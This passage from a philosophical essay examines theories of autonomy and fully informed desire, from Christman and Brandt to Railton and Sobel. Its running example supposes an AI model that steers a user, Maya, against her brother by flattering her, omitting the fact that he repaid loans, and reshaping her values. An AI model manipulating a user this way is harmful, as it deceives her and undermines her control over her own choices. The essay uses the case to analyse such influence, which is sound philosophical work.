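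### Alice's addiction

Mele had first criticized Christman in a 1993 reply to the original test. He describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to addict herself to heroin so that she can study the experience directly. She succeeds, then discovers that the experiment is more dangerous than she realized. She rationally judges that she should get rid of her desire for heroin at once, but she can't. Like Schnieder's addict, she passes Christman's 1991 test but fails the 2009 one.

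Mele concludes that developing a desire autonomously is different from continuing to have it autonomously, and that both are different from being autonomous in how the desire influences one's actions. He proposed that a person has a desire autonomously only if they are able to shed it or do not rationally judge it best to shed it. Weimer notes that Mele left this requirement out of his full theory two years later. Christman's 2009 test gives the right result for Alice because it gives more weight to her present attitude, but this also makes the test vulnerable to the case of Beth.

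### Mild and deep alienation

Quante argues that the 2009 test uses "alienation" ambiguously. In the mild sense, a person is alienated from a trait if she rejects it. In the deep sense, her rejection is so severe that it threatens her integrity and her capacity to act. If even mild alienation rules out autonomy, Christman's test is nearly as demanding as the wholehearted identification he wanted to replace. If only deep alienation does, the test is very easy to pass. A man could dislike his snobbery, wish he were rid of it, and still count as autonomous with respect to it as long as he kept functioning.

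According to Quante, people can approve of their own traits wholeheartedly or with reservations, reject them mildly or deeply, judge them unimportant, or leave the question open. Christman and Frankfurt agree about wholehearted approval and deep rejection, but Quante objects that neither says enough about the verdicts in between.

Quante's solution is to stop treating a person's verdict on her own traits as decisive. He argues that someone who examines a trait and rejects it is exercising her autonomy, not showing that she lacks it. Her autonomy depends on her capacity to evaluate herself, and deep alienation is a problem only because it damages that capacity or her ability to act. Quante would presume that adults are autonomous unless someone gives a good reason to doubt it in a particular case.

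This works well as a rule for how to treat people, because they don't have to prove that their lives are their own. It is less useful for judging an influence, because Maya's capacity for self-evaluation is much the same in all three versions. Evidence of manipulation could be the reason for doubt, but we would then need a theory of manipulation to say whether the doubt was justified.

### Judging on someone else's behalf

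Because Christman's test relies on what people would conclude if they reflected, it applies even to people who have never done so. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this conflicts with Christman's politics. Christman wants members of marginalized groups to be able to speak for themselves about their interests. But if hypothetical reflection is enough, other people can work out whether someone's commitments are autonomous without asking her. The reviewer argues that we have reason to defer to people about their own lives only if they have actually thought about those lives.

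Quante adds a dilemma about the standard an outsider should use. If the outsider reasons from the person's own psychology, any distortion in it will affect the result, but if the outsider relies on general assumptions about what people need or what is reasonable, the result may no longer reflect that person. Christman intends the outsider to reason from the person's own psychology, and he deals with distortions by excluding factors that distort reflection. His solution therefore depends heavily on a list of factors that he leaves open.

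Pugh objects that the reaction may be a poor guide to autonomy even when it is easy to predict. In Pugh's example, Alex loathes Ben, but a well-researched speech by Ben changes Alex's mind about a government policy. Alex feels alienated from his new opinion simply because it came from Ben. He formed it by listening to good arguments, so it seems wrong to say that it isn't his own. Christman can partly answer this, because his test concerns basic values and requires the alienation to persist through reflection in varied conditions. Alex may get over his annoyance, but if he never does, Christman has to accept a verdict that depends more on Alex's dislike of Ben than on how Alex was persuaded.

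### Contentment after an oppressive upbringing

Some critics think Christman's test is too easy to pass for people whose society has taught them to accept less than they deserve. Pugh gives the example of a woman who wants cosmetic surgery because she lives in a society that judges women by their looks. She may know where the desire came from and still endorse it. Natalie Stoljar argues that when oppressive norms have shaped a person's preference, the person's endorsement of it can't show that it is autonomous. The norms may also have shaped the standards the person uses to assess it.

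Critics differ over what else autonomy requires. Stoljar and, in his early work, Paul Benson required an ability to recognize the reasons or norms that really apply to one's choices. In Benson's example, a student who thinks her worth depends on her appearance can reflect perfectly well but may be unable to see that this belief is false. Benson later required a sense of one's own worth instead. Marina Oshana requires a form of substantive independence, so being content with a life under another person's control isn't enough.

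Christman defends his view by arguing that limits on content would disqualify many people with traditional values from counting as autonomous. A soldier may live by a code of honour that requires unconditional obedience, and a religious woman may accept a subordinate role after long thought. In *The Politics of Persons*, Christman wants a politics of liberation to leave room for many voices, "even those who endorse traditional and authoritarian value systems". A theory on which such people don't govern themselves gives others a reason to discount what they say. Pugh similarly worries that these theories would present paternalism as a way of respecting autonomy.

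Christman also doubts that the usual examples count against his view. In his notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy, he points out that procedural theories already require that endorsement not occur under conditions that effectively prevent reflection, and says it is unclear whether victims of oppression would meet this requirement. That depends on the victim. It is plausible that a girl whose family kept her out of school and punished her questions would fail it, but much less plausible that Benson's student, who is well educated and has many friends, would.

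Part of the disagreement may be about what "autonomy" means. Pugh suspects that some critics mean an ideal of independence and equal standing, while Christman means living by one's own values. A contented subordinate may live by her own values without being independent or having equal standing. This distinction doesn't fully answer Stoljar, who doubts that the woman's values are her own in any sense that should reassure us.

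### Responsiveness to reasons

Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, defends the kind of alternative that Stoljar and the early Benson proposed. He criticizes what he calls formal theories, including Frankfurt's, Dworkin's and Christman's. These theories are content-neutral and place no substantive limits on the attitudes and capacities behind people's choices. Knutzen argues that autonomy should require the capacity to recognize and respond to genuine reasons and values, an account he develops further in his dissertation, *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (2020).

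One of Knutzen's three objections to formal theories is that autonomy implies responsibility. People earn or lose esteem by how they run their lives, and they have a strong claim against others who interfere with them for their own good. Knutzen thinks both presuppose more than consistent attitudes. Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, which Talbert discusses, helps show why. A vicious dictator raised JoJo to be like him, so JoJo is at peace with his own cruelty and can't see what is wrong with it. If JoJo isn't responsible for his cruelty, and autonomy implies responsibility, then he isn't autonomous either, however well his attitudes fit together.

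Another objection is that formal theories treat facts and values differently for no good reason. Versions B and C of Maya's story illustrate the problem. Maya's ignorance of the repaid loans seems to undermine her control over her decision. If losing sight of a fact can do this, it is unclear why losing sight of something valuable, such as her tie to her brother, could not. Formal theorists can reply that people agree more about loans than about family duty. That explains why it is safer to correct facts, but it doesn't explain why only facts matter to autonomy.

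Knutzen's remaining objection is that formal theories can't explain why a person's autonomous choice gives others a reason to respect it. If people can choose autonomously without being able to appreciate what is worth choosing, it is hard to see why others should defer to such a choice more than to any other preference. Christman could answer that people deserve a say over their own lives even if they judge badly. Knutzen can accept much of this, because he requires only the capacity to respond to genuine reasons, and a person with that capacity can choose badly and still be autonomous.

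This requirement is milder than a ban on particular ways of life, and the religious woman could satisfy it if she understands what she is giving up. But someone still has to say which reasons are genuine. In version C, Maya can follow an argument for seeing her brother but may find that it no longer moves her. We would have to know how much she really owes her brother before we could decide whether she has lost the capacity Knutzen describes or has simply changed her mind.

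## What a fully informed version of the person would want

Full-information accounts are mainly theories of what is good for a person, not of autonomy. We can use them to judge whether a change benefits someone, but not whether the change is her own, because a person can benefit from changes that aren't her own and be harmed by changes that are.

Suppose that in version B, Maya's brother has been stealing from a savings account he manages for them both. Neither Maya nor the assistant knows. The assistant flatters her and leaves out the repaid loans, as before, and she comes to believe that her brother exploits her. The belief is now true, but only by luck, because nothing that led her to it involved the savings. If Maya knew everything, she might well want to stop seeing him. If so, the assistant has given her a desire that is good for her, but the way it did this makes it doubtful that the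 desire is her own.

Conversely, a desire can be a person's own even if she would drop it once fully informed. For example, a woman may have loved climbing since she was a girl and thought hard about the risks, but have an undiagnosed heart condition. Her desire to climb this summer is as much her own as any desire could be, but she would drop it if she knew about her heart.

Some philosophers think the two questions are connected. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* discusses Jack and Jill, who both want to bark at people wearing ties. Most people find it plausible that doing this is part of Jill's good but not of Jack's, whose desire is alien to him. If they are right, a theory that bases a person's good on her desires may also need to say which desires are her own. A full-information theorist could answer that Jack would lose the desire, or want to lose it, if he understood himself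 better. That may be true of Jack, but it isn't guaranteed for everyone with an alien desire.

### Informed desire from Sidgwick to Rawls

The simplest desire-based theory is that whatever a person wants is good for her. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, attributes this view to Thomas Hobbes and objects that people often want things they know are bad for them on the whole. A man may drink champagne although he is sure it will disagree with him. He foresees the discomfort but doesn't feel it yet, so it weakens his desire too little to stop him. People are also sometimes disappointed when they get what they wanted.

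Sidgwick proposes that a thing is desirable when a person would desire it if she thought she could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like. This covers only the thing itself, so his account of what is good for someone on the whole must also include the consequences of pursuing it.

Sidgwick thinks a choice can be bad for someone even if she never regrets it, because some kinds of conduct change what people want and leave them preferring a lesser good to a greater one. He thinks a man is even worse off if he never recovers from this and dies as contented as a pig. He therefore defines a man's future good as what he would want now if he could accurately foresee and fully imagine the consequences of everything he could do.

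The point about regret applies to version C. If Maya is still happy in ten years that she dropped her brother, this doesn't prove that the change was good for her, since the assistant also changed the values she judges it by. Sidgwick's definition uses her view before the consequences arrive. But for an influence that has already happened, it is unclear whether "now" in his definition means the first evening or six weeks later. On the first evening, she would compare a life with her brother and a life without him by her old values. Six weeks later, she would use the new ones.

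Sidgwick found this definition intelligible but did not fully accept it. He thought it closer to common sense to say that the calm desire for one's own good has the authority of reason. A definition based only on actual and hypothetical desires leaves out this authority.

Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, traces the idea from Sidgwick to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls bases a person's good on the most rational long-term plan of life for her, the one she would choose after careful reflection. She would consider, in light of all the relevant facts, what it would be like to carry out the plans open to her, and choose the one that would best fulfil her more fundamental desires. Rawls thus considers whole lives rather than single desires, which suits Maya's case. Her desire to avoid her brother might look sensible on its own but fit badly into any life she would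 choose, perhaps because all her plans include looking after their mother with him.

Full-information accounts, like the content-neutral theories of autonomy, don't require a person's plan to be admirable. Rawls imagines a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Some defenders hope that full information would lead people to give up such aims, but Heathwood sees no reason why it always would.

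Sobel (2009) argues in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information makes a person's desires a better guide to her good because it gives her a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it and still love it once he tries it. Sobel compares the theory to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best, in which the testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order. They do this so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to her toothpaste, and they don't decide beforehand which flavour she ought to like.

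Heathwood doubts that a theory of a person's good needs informed desires. His example is a man who longs for cherry pie, unaware that he has become allergic to cherries. On the informed-desire view, the pie isn't good for him because he wouldn't want it if he knew about the allergy. Heathwood thinks we can instead say that eating the pie is good in itself for him but bad on the whole, since it will frustrate many of his other desires, such as not feeling sick and going on a hike. This explanation works well for the pie but less well for influences that change many desires at once. In version B, dropping her brother would frustrate Maya's desire for his company at Christmas, but in version C the assistant may have worn that desire away too, so that dropping him would frustrate fewer of her desires.

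### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt turned the idea of informed desire into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly calls to mind information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure or be produced by it, and irrational if it would not survive. Brandt wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

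The name is misleading, as Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, because Brandt did not mean any existing school of therapy. He kept only the parts of therapists' methods that work through facts and logic. He ruled out the prestige of another person, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because each could bring in someone else's values. The procedure would therefore exclude most of what Maya's assistant did in version B. Its flattery worked as a reward, even when what it told her was true.

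The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008) define the available information as everything the person could in theory learn from the science of her own time. She receives it in an ideally vivid way if she is alert, gets plenty of detail, and has no doubt that it is true.

Vividness matters because people can know a fact without it affecting what they want. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* imagines a person of twenty who knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but who can't worry much about something so far away. Like Sidgwick's champagne drinker, he has no false belief to correct. Under Brandt's procedure, he would go over the facts until they affected his desire to start smoking, and perhaps extinguished it.

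Brandt applies the procedure to intrinsic desires, those for something for its own sake. Desires for something as a means are easier to criticize, since one can show that the means won't work. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the main targets as idiosyncratic associations from childhood, which people learn when two things happen together and then extend to things that seem similar.

In an invented example, Leo has disliked parties since he was seven, when the other children at a birthday party laughed at him until he cried. He no longer expects anyone to laugh at him but still hates being at parties for its own sake, so his aversion is intrinsic. To apply Brandt's procedure, Leo pictures that afternoon in detail whenever an invitation arrives, including how young the children were and how soon they forgot about it. He then pictures the parties he has been to since, where people were kind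 or ignored him. Nobody calls his aversion silly or praises him for getting over it. If the aversion fades after some weeks of this, and would stay away as long as he kept the facts in mind, it was irrational.

Leo also can't bear to leave food on his plate. His grandmother, who had gone hungry as a child, taught him this before he could talk much. He knows that finishing his potatoes feeds nobody else, and that he often feels uncomfortable afterwards. He pictures all this as vividly as he pictured the party, for just as long, and still wants to clear his plate. This desire is rational on Brandt's definition, and Brandt accepted that desires people learn very early may resist all the facts and still count as rational.

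Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. An alcoholic who has lost his job, his family and his friends may understand his situation perfectly well and still want to drink as much as ever, which would make his desire rational. Sennett suggests it may be more natural to divide desires into three groups. Facts and logic would weaken or remove irrational desires, create or strengthen rational ones, and have no effect on non-rational ones.

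His proposal would make an endorsement test more informative. If the assistant had instilled Maya's love of independence so deeply that no fact could shift it, Brandt would have to call it rational. The value would have passed only because it was so firmly fixed, yet calling it rational might sound like a defence of what the assistant did. Under the three-way division, the verdict would be that the facts neither support the value nor count against it.

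### Railton's ideal adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, acknowledges a debt to Brandt but gives the person far more information and a different question to answer. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete knowledge of A's body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history. The result is A+, who also makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. Something is good for A if it satisfies an interest that A+ would identify in this way.

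Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He longs for a glass of milk because it reminds him of home, and he hopes it will settle his stomach. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel, and that milk would make this worse. He also knows that plenty of clear fluids would soon help, even with the homesickness. Even knowing how unappealing Lonnie would find them, Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear fluids instead of milk.

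According to Railton, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make the fluids good for him. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to drink them, but Lonnie-Plus's wanting this doesn't make them good for him. An ideal adviser's endorsement is therefore closer to a perfectly reliable report on what is good for someone. On Frankfurt's account, by contrast, a person makes a desire more truly her own by endorsing it.

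Another traveller, Tad, is as ill as Lonnie, but he wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers. He may know the standard treatment for dehydration, or he may just feel like drinking water. Railton points out that Tad's wants match his interests in both cases, though we would normally say he knew what was good for him only if he knew the treatment. If Maya's brother has been stealing from her savings, she is like the Tad who just felt like drinking water. Her desire matches her interests, but not because she understands them.

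Railton thinks his account also explains why people care what they would want if they knew more. Someone who wonders whether a thing she wants is good for her usually suspects that she knows too little about it, or that a few striking features have captivated her. If she learned that a fully informed version of herself would still want her to want it, she would worry less. If she learned the opposite, she would probably count this against acting on the desire, even if the desire didn't go away. If someone finds out that an assistant has shown her only one side of her brother, she has good reason to have this kind of doubt.

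Railton allows more information than Brandt does, and this can change the verdict. A man who took up smoking in 1900 probably could not have learned from the science of his day what it would do to his lungs. His desire to smoke might have survived Brandt's procedure, but Railton's adviser would have wanted him not to have it. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare question why only established science should count, since undiscovered facts can harm people just as much. This objection seems right for judging what is good for the smoker, but Brandt's limit is fairer for judging whether it was reasonable of him to want to smoke.

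### Wanting something for one's actual self

The informed self may be too different from the actual person for us simply to ask what it wants for itself. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, points out that giving him caviar now would not benefit him, even if he would love it after educating his palate. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. That self may long to work on a hard problem, but this tells us little about what would make the labourer's life go well.

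The desires of A+, the fully informed version of a person A, can differ from the desires A+ would want to have in A's place. Knowledge is the clearest case. A+ doesn't want more information, because there is none left to get. But as Railton says, A+ might still want to want more knowledge if it were in A's place.

Suppose Maya-Plus knows everything about Maya's brother, including the repaid loans. She has no wish to look at his bank statements or ask their mother what happened, because she already knows. If what is good for Maya were whatever Maya-Plus wants for herself, Maya would gain nothing by finding out about the loans, even though she doesn't know about them. Railton's question gives a better answer, because Maya-Plus would consider what it is like to have only Maya's lopsided set of facts, and would want Maya to want to ask.

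In another paper from 1986, "Facts and Values", which Shemmer quotes, Railton defines a person's good as what he would want himself to want or pursue if he considered his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of errors in thinking. Like Frankfurt's second-order volition, this is a wish about the person's desires, but it belongs to a hypothetical self rather than the actual person. Critics doubt that such a self is possible or has authority over the actual person, and Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the account can hardly achieve all its aims.

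The adviser may also care little about the person's autonomy. Shemmer points out that being fully informed and reasonable doesn't obviously make someone care about it. If Maya's brother is stealing from her, Maya-Plus might be content for the assistant to use flattery to turn Maya against him, especially if an honest conversation would probably fail.

Shemmer therefore proposes a minimal autonomy constraint. The informed self may give only advice that the actual self could in principle reasonably accept, meaning that someone the actual self has good reason to trust could see the justification for it. This rules out, for example, advising a religious conversion that the informed self found appealing but could not justify to anyone else. It wouldn't rule out advising Maya to leave her brother, because a trusted friend who learned of the theft would immediately see the justification. The constraint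 requires that the advice be justifiable in terms of Maya's reasons, but it doesn't consider how she actually came to want to leave.

### Who judges, and what they judge

On Brandt's account, the judge is the actual person after she has gone over the facts repeatedly. Her desire passes the test if she still has it, even if she doesn't approve of it or have any view about it. This is an unusually thin kind of endorsement. Leo's desire to clear his plate would pass if he still had it, even if he were embarrassed about it.

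On Railton's account, the judge of Maya's desires is Maya-Plus, a hypothetical version of her with complete information and no errors of reasoning. Maya-Plus considers whether she would want Maya, given Maya's limitations, to have or pursue a certain desire. She knows what Maya thinks of the desire, but Maya's opinion doesn't decide the matter. A test of this kind could therefore fail a desire that Maya wholeheartedly approves of, or pass one that she is ashamed of.

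In version A, both accounts will probably support Maya's desire to stop seeing her brother if he really does exploit her and she still cares about being treated fairly. In the original version B, where he doesn't exploit her, learning about the repaid loans would probably remove the desire under Brandt's procedure, and Maya-Plus wouldn't want her to have it.

Version C depends on whether full information would also correct her values. Both accounts start from the person as she is, which would now mean a Maya who puts independence first. Railton suggests that the starting point may matter less than it seems, because people whose desires differ a lot usually have very different beliefs, and their desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. If A+'s beliefs are completely fixed, which Railton calls "another big 'if'", then A+'s desires may be largely fixed too.

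If he is right, the Maya of the first evening and the Maya of six weeks later might want much the same thing once both were fully informed. Full information could then undo the assistant's effect on her values. But it seems just as possible that both would know exactly what a life with her brother would be like, including how she would feel, and still disagree about whether his company was worth the loss of freedom. Maya-Plus would then share Maya's new values, including the assistant's influence on them.

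### Facts about the brother and facts about the assistant

On Railton's account, A+ knows the person's history. So Maya-Plus knows both how her brother behaved and how the assistant influenced her, but these two kinds of fact affect her verdict differently.

If the actual Maya learns that the assistant left things out, she has a reason to distrust her picture of her brother. Maya-Plus already knows that he repaid the loans, so learning that the assistant hid this would tell her nothing more about him.

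Facts about the assistant can still matter to her in other ways. She might see that Maya's desire rests on a mistake about the loans and that discovering it will shake Maya, and so want Maya to look into the loans before doing anything final. She might also hate the idea of living by a desire that came from flattery, and want Maya to be free of it for that reason alone. But she would have other preferences, and could decide that being rid of a thieving brother mattered more. Brandt's procedure can also use facts about a desire's origins, as when Leo thinks back to the birthday party, but those facts count against a desire only if thinking about them weakens it.

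Christman's test of non-alienation, by contrast, requires an adequate account of how an attitude arose but not knowledge of every relevant fact. The two approaches therefore disagree about Maya if her brother is secretly stealing from her savings. On Christman's test, she learns about the flattery and the missing facts, including the repaid loans, but not about the theft, because it played no part in forming her desire. As far as she can see, her brother has done nothing wrong, so she will probably repudiate her hostility towards him as something the assistant put there. Maya-Plus knows about the theft and would want Maya to keep her distance from him.

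A friend who had discovered the theft would have good reason to side with Maya-Plus and discourage a reconciliation, but he would also have to tell Maya about it. The theft justifies avoiding her brother, but until someone tells her, she is acting on reasons she got from an assistant that misled her.

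## Objections to the fully informed judge

Maya-Plus's verdicts have been easy to work out so far because they depended on a few facts about loans and a savings account. But Railton's adviser knows everything about the person's circumstances, and presumably also what each life open to her would be like. Several philosophers have doubted that such an adviser could give a definite answer, or one that the actual person would have reason to care about.

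### The same facts, presented differently

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that knowing all the facts doesn't settle what a person would want. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be fully informed in the relevant sense, a person must represent the facts to herself vividly enough for them to affect her desires.
2. There are several accurate and vivid ways to represent the same facts.
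3. Some of them would leave her wanting different things.
4. The idea of full information doesn't single out one of them as correct.
5. So there may be no single answer to what she would want if she were fully informed.

Suppose Maya's brother borrowed £5,000 from her and has repaid £4,000. Someone could tell her that he has repaid four-fifths of the money or that he still owes her £1,000. She can work out either statement from the other, but the first makes him sound reliable and the second keeps her resentful. Mental images can vary even more. She could imagine him selling his guitar to make the latest payment, or grinning as he asked for the loan, and both images might be accurate. Giving her every version wouldn't remove this influence, because she would have to take them in some order and the early ones could affect how she hears the rest.

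The fully informed version of a person is also indeterminate. Nobody can know everything, so Maya's mind would have to be altered, and Velleman, quoted in Campbell's *Phenomenal Well-Being* (2006), says that "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick". One way of enlarging Maya's memory might leave her as affectionate as she is now, while another might preserve every family quarrel in perfect detail and make her bitter. As Campbell notes, specifying one alteration might be arbitrary, and there is also a risk of picking it for the verdict it produces.

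A defender can accept that some questions about a person's good have no answer. The verdict is clear if Maya would want to see her brother under every accurate presentation and every suitable alteration, but there is no verdict if her answer varies. Having no verdict seems reasonable in close cases, but choices about family may produce many of them.

Campbell avoids the problem by asking instead how good a life is from the inside, so his judge only has to rate how satisfying each life felt. He expects all competent judges to agree about this, however one idealizes them, and suggests that even a lab rat might be able to give the ratings by pressing levers. But he also allows that a person's most satisfying life could be that of a serial killer, which most people wouldn't want for their actual selves even if they knew this. His judges may well agree about how satisfying a life feels, but someone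 can recognize that a life would feel good without endorsing it.

### Lives that one has to live to understand

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubted that anyone could have all the information in the first place. In a phrase that Bramble quotes in a review of Sobel's book *From Valuing to Value* (2016), his worry is about "uniting the experience of all lives we could lead into a single consciousness". One can set out the argument like this:

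1. To compare the lives open to her, a person must know what each of them would be like.
2. For some lives no description conveys this, so she would have to live them.
3. While living one life, she either remembers the others or doesn't.
4. If she remembers them, she doesn't experience the life as someone who had lived only that one.
5. If she forgets them, she has to recover all the memories before she can compare the lives, and there is no good reason to treat the resulting judge as authoritative.
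6. So nobody could compare all the lives open to her in the way that full-information accounts require.

In the **serial version**, the idealized person lives one life after another and remembers the earlier ones. Sobel points out that a person has many possible first kisses, but after several of them she can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody. Campbell's example is the assassination of John F. Kennedy. If all of a person's possible lives include 1963, the news will shock her properly only in the first one she lives.

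The distortion is worse for lives that depend on trust or ignorance. Suppose that in one possible life Maya trusts her brother until she dies, and in another she discovers that he has been stealing and cuts ties with him. If Maya-Plus lives the life with the discovery first, she will bring its suspicions into the trusting life and never find out what the trust was like. If she lives them in the other order, she will go through the estrangement with a lifetime of happy memories that the Maya who lived only that life would not have had.

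According to Campbell, Don Loeb raises a different worry, that the repetition of living so many lives can itself change people's reactions, for instance by making them bored, bitter or indifferent. By her four-hundredth life, Maya-Plus might not care much about anyone's brother, even if she remembered each life accurately.

The **amnesia version** is meant to prevent both kinds of distortion. Before each life, the idealized person forgets who she is, and afterwards she recovers her memories. Campbell compares this to a series of dreams that seem real while they last and that the dreamer recalls vividly on waking. Each life now feels as it would to someone who had lived no other, so repetition can't bore her.

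The fully informed judge would still have to compare the lives. She would suddenly remember loving and despising the same people, and holding contradictory convictions. Sobel suggests that she might go mad. She might also find the actual person's life so limited that she would wish that person dead, which would be poor advice.

Sobel calls another objection the problem of too many voices. Campbell illustrates it with Susan, who is fifty. We could idealize her as she was at five, as she was at twenty, or as she is now. We could also wait until the end of her life, when she will have the most experience, but her life could end in many ways, each giving us a different Susan. These judges could all live through the same set of lives and still rank them differently, because each starts with her own priorities. Amnesia stops one life from affecting the experience of another, but it doesn't remove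 the priorities each judge started with.

Part of Sobel's case depends on ordinary human weaknesses, so a defender could stipulate a judge who doesn't go mad. That seems fair, since the judge is imaginary. But the more we strengthen her mind, the more ways there are to do it, which brings back Velleman's problem.

### Whether the informed self has authority

Connie Rosati's 1995 article "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" contains two objections. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, explains that one of them assumes the informed self is possible and disputes its authority:

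1. Something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about.
2. To understand all her options, her informed self may need emotional capacities that she lacks.
3. Someone with those capacities may care about different things.
4. So the actual person may not care about what her informed self wants for her, and its wishes may then fail to fix what is good for her.

In Norlin's example, a person freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this makes them feel, her informed self has to empathize with them. But if the actual person has no empathy, her informed self's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants her to. Shemmer mentions Rosati's further worry that becoming fully informed would change a person so much that we couldn't be sure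 it hadn't given her repugnant traits. For example, someone who knew every lie she had ever been told might become contemptuous of people in general.

Railton has a good answer to the pie objection, because his adviser wants things for the actual person in her actual position. The empathy objection is harder to answer. The informed version of the tactless person may want her to be gentler because it has come to care about her friends. Its advice may then rest on concerns she doesn't share, but if it had to set aside everything it came to care about by learning more, there would be little point in informing it.

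People sometimes take advice from others whose concerns they only partly share, so the objection doesn't show that the informed self never has authority. Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what such an adviser wanted for them. But people who trust an adviser usually believe the adviser wishes them well, and being well informed doesn't guarantee goodwill.

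Shemmer's minimal autonomy constraint would give the actual person a reason to listen, because it allows only advice that can be justified to her. But Shemmer concedes that it conflicts with common intuitions about what is good for people. For example, learning the cello could be good for a boy who would come to love it only after ten years of practice, even if nothing anyone could tell him now would give him good reason to start.

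Rosati also complains that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, which makes it hard to address what kind of person she should become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count personal ideals among a person's motives. In version C, Maya may no longer feel much loyalty to her brother but still have the ideal of being a good sister. Maya-Plus would then start from that ideal too. This reply doesn't help if the assistant has also changed Maya's ideals.

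Rosati's other objection is that the informed self is impossible. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy, because eating one doesn't change a person's tastes. But when she chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, she is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain kind of person. Norlin describes a judge who could appreciate both as so chameleon-like that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

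Campbell concedes that nobody could fully appreciate a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same moment. But he points out that people compare chocolate and strawberry even though nobody can fully appreciate both at once. This is a good reply to the demand for simultaneous appreciation. However, Campbell's judge only has to remember which life felt better, whereas Railton's judge needs values because she has to want one of the lives for the actual person.

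The informed judge could keep the actual person's values wherever information doesn't change them, which is probably what Railton intends. Her choice between the two lives would then partly reflect the values the person happened to start with, which in version C came from the assistant. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine the informed self raises difficult problems, not that such a self is impossible. He seems right, but a test that relies on what this self would want needs some way around those problems.

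### Why idealize desires at all?

David Enoch's 2005 article "Why Idealize?" challenges the motive for informing the judge. Sobel quotes his example of a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's batteries because there is a correct time, and the watch may fail to show it. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong, and there would be no such reason to charge the batteries.

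Enoch thinks desire-based theories of a person's good face the same problem. If a person's desires make things good for her, they don't track a good that exists independently of them, so it is unclear what improving them could achieve. Defenders can't rely on actual desires, because these give implausible results, as Sidgwick's champagne drinker shows. But if they idealize desires just to get more plausible results, the idealization is ad hoc, or it shows that they already believe in a good that doesn't depend on desire.

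Enoch exempts from his objection theorists who openly revise the ordinary idea of value, such as those who argue that it is confused and offer informed desire as the best replacement. Sobel points out that many leading defenders of informed-desire accounts, including Brandt and Railton, proposed them as revisions of this kind, so the exemption covers much of Enoch's target.

Sobel also answers more directly that the idealization does track independent facts, but these are facts about what the options are like, not about which option is good. In his example, a woman wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. In one sense she does want to marry him, but she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If a theory bases her good on what she wants, it makes sense to use the desires she would have if she knew what the marriage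 would actually be like.

Enoch also argues that informed desires lose what made desire-based theories attractive, their connection with the actual person. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and a visitor who refused to ask because the desires he formed after hearing the answer might be alien to him would be very odd. Enoch rejects this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

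Sobel's answer is convincing, but it doesn't fully justify Railton's adviser. It gives a reason to show Maya accurately what life without her brother would be like, but not to make her braver or less sentimental, unless she needs those changes to see that life accurately.

His answer also makes his own earlier objection more pressing, because if idealizing is meant to give people a perfect forecast of their options, it matters whether anyone could have one. King (2019), in another review of *From Valuing to Value*, finds it frustrating that Sobel defends full information late in the book after being so pessimistic about it near the beginning.

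### Asking for less information

One response is to require less information. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. If "full information" meant everything she was capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that people avoid false beliefs, and David Lewis required only that they imagine their options accurately. In Williams's best-known example, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin. He needs to know what is in the bottle, but he doesn't need to experience every alternative.

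One version of this reply requires only information relevant to the choice. But if a fact is relevant when learning it would change what the person wants, we can't be sure which facts are relevant without testing all of them on her. In practice, someone has to select the facts, and selecting facts was one of the ways the assistant misled Maya in version B. Including facts on both sides and letting the person ask for more would reduce this danger but not remove it.

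Bramble describes a postscript to the 1994 paper in which Sobel suggests a different way to demand less of the informed person. She might only need to compare possible futures in pairs, without comparing every option with every other. It might even be possible to assess a life by itself. We could work out how far her preferences within that life are satisfied, say 74 percent, and use that figure to say how much the life benefits her.

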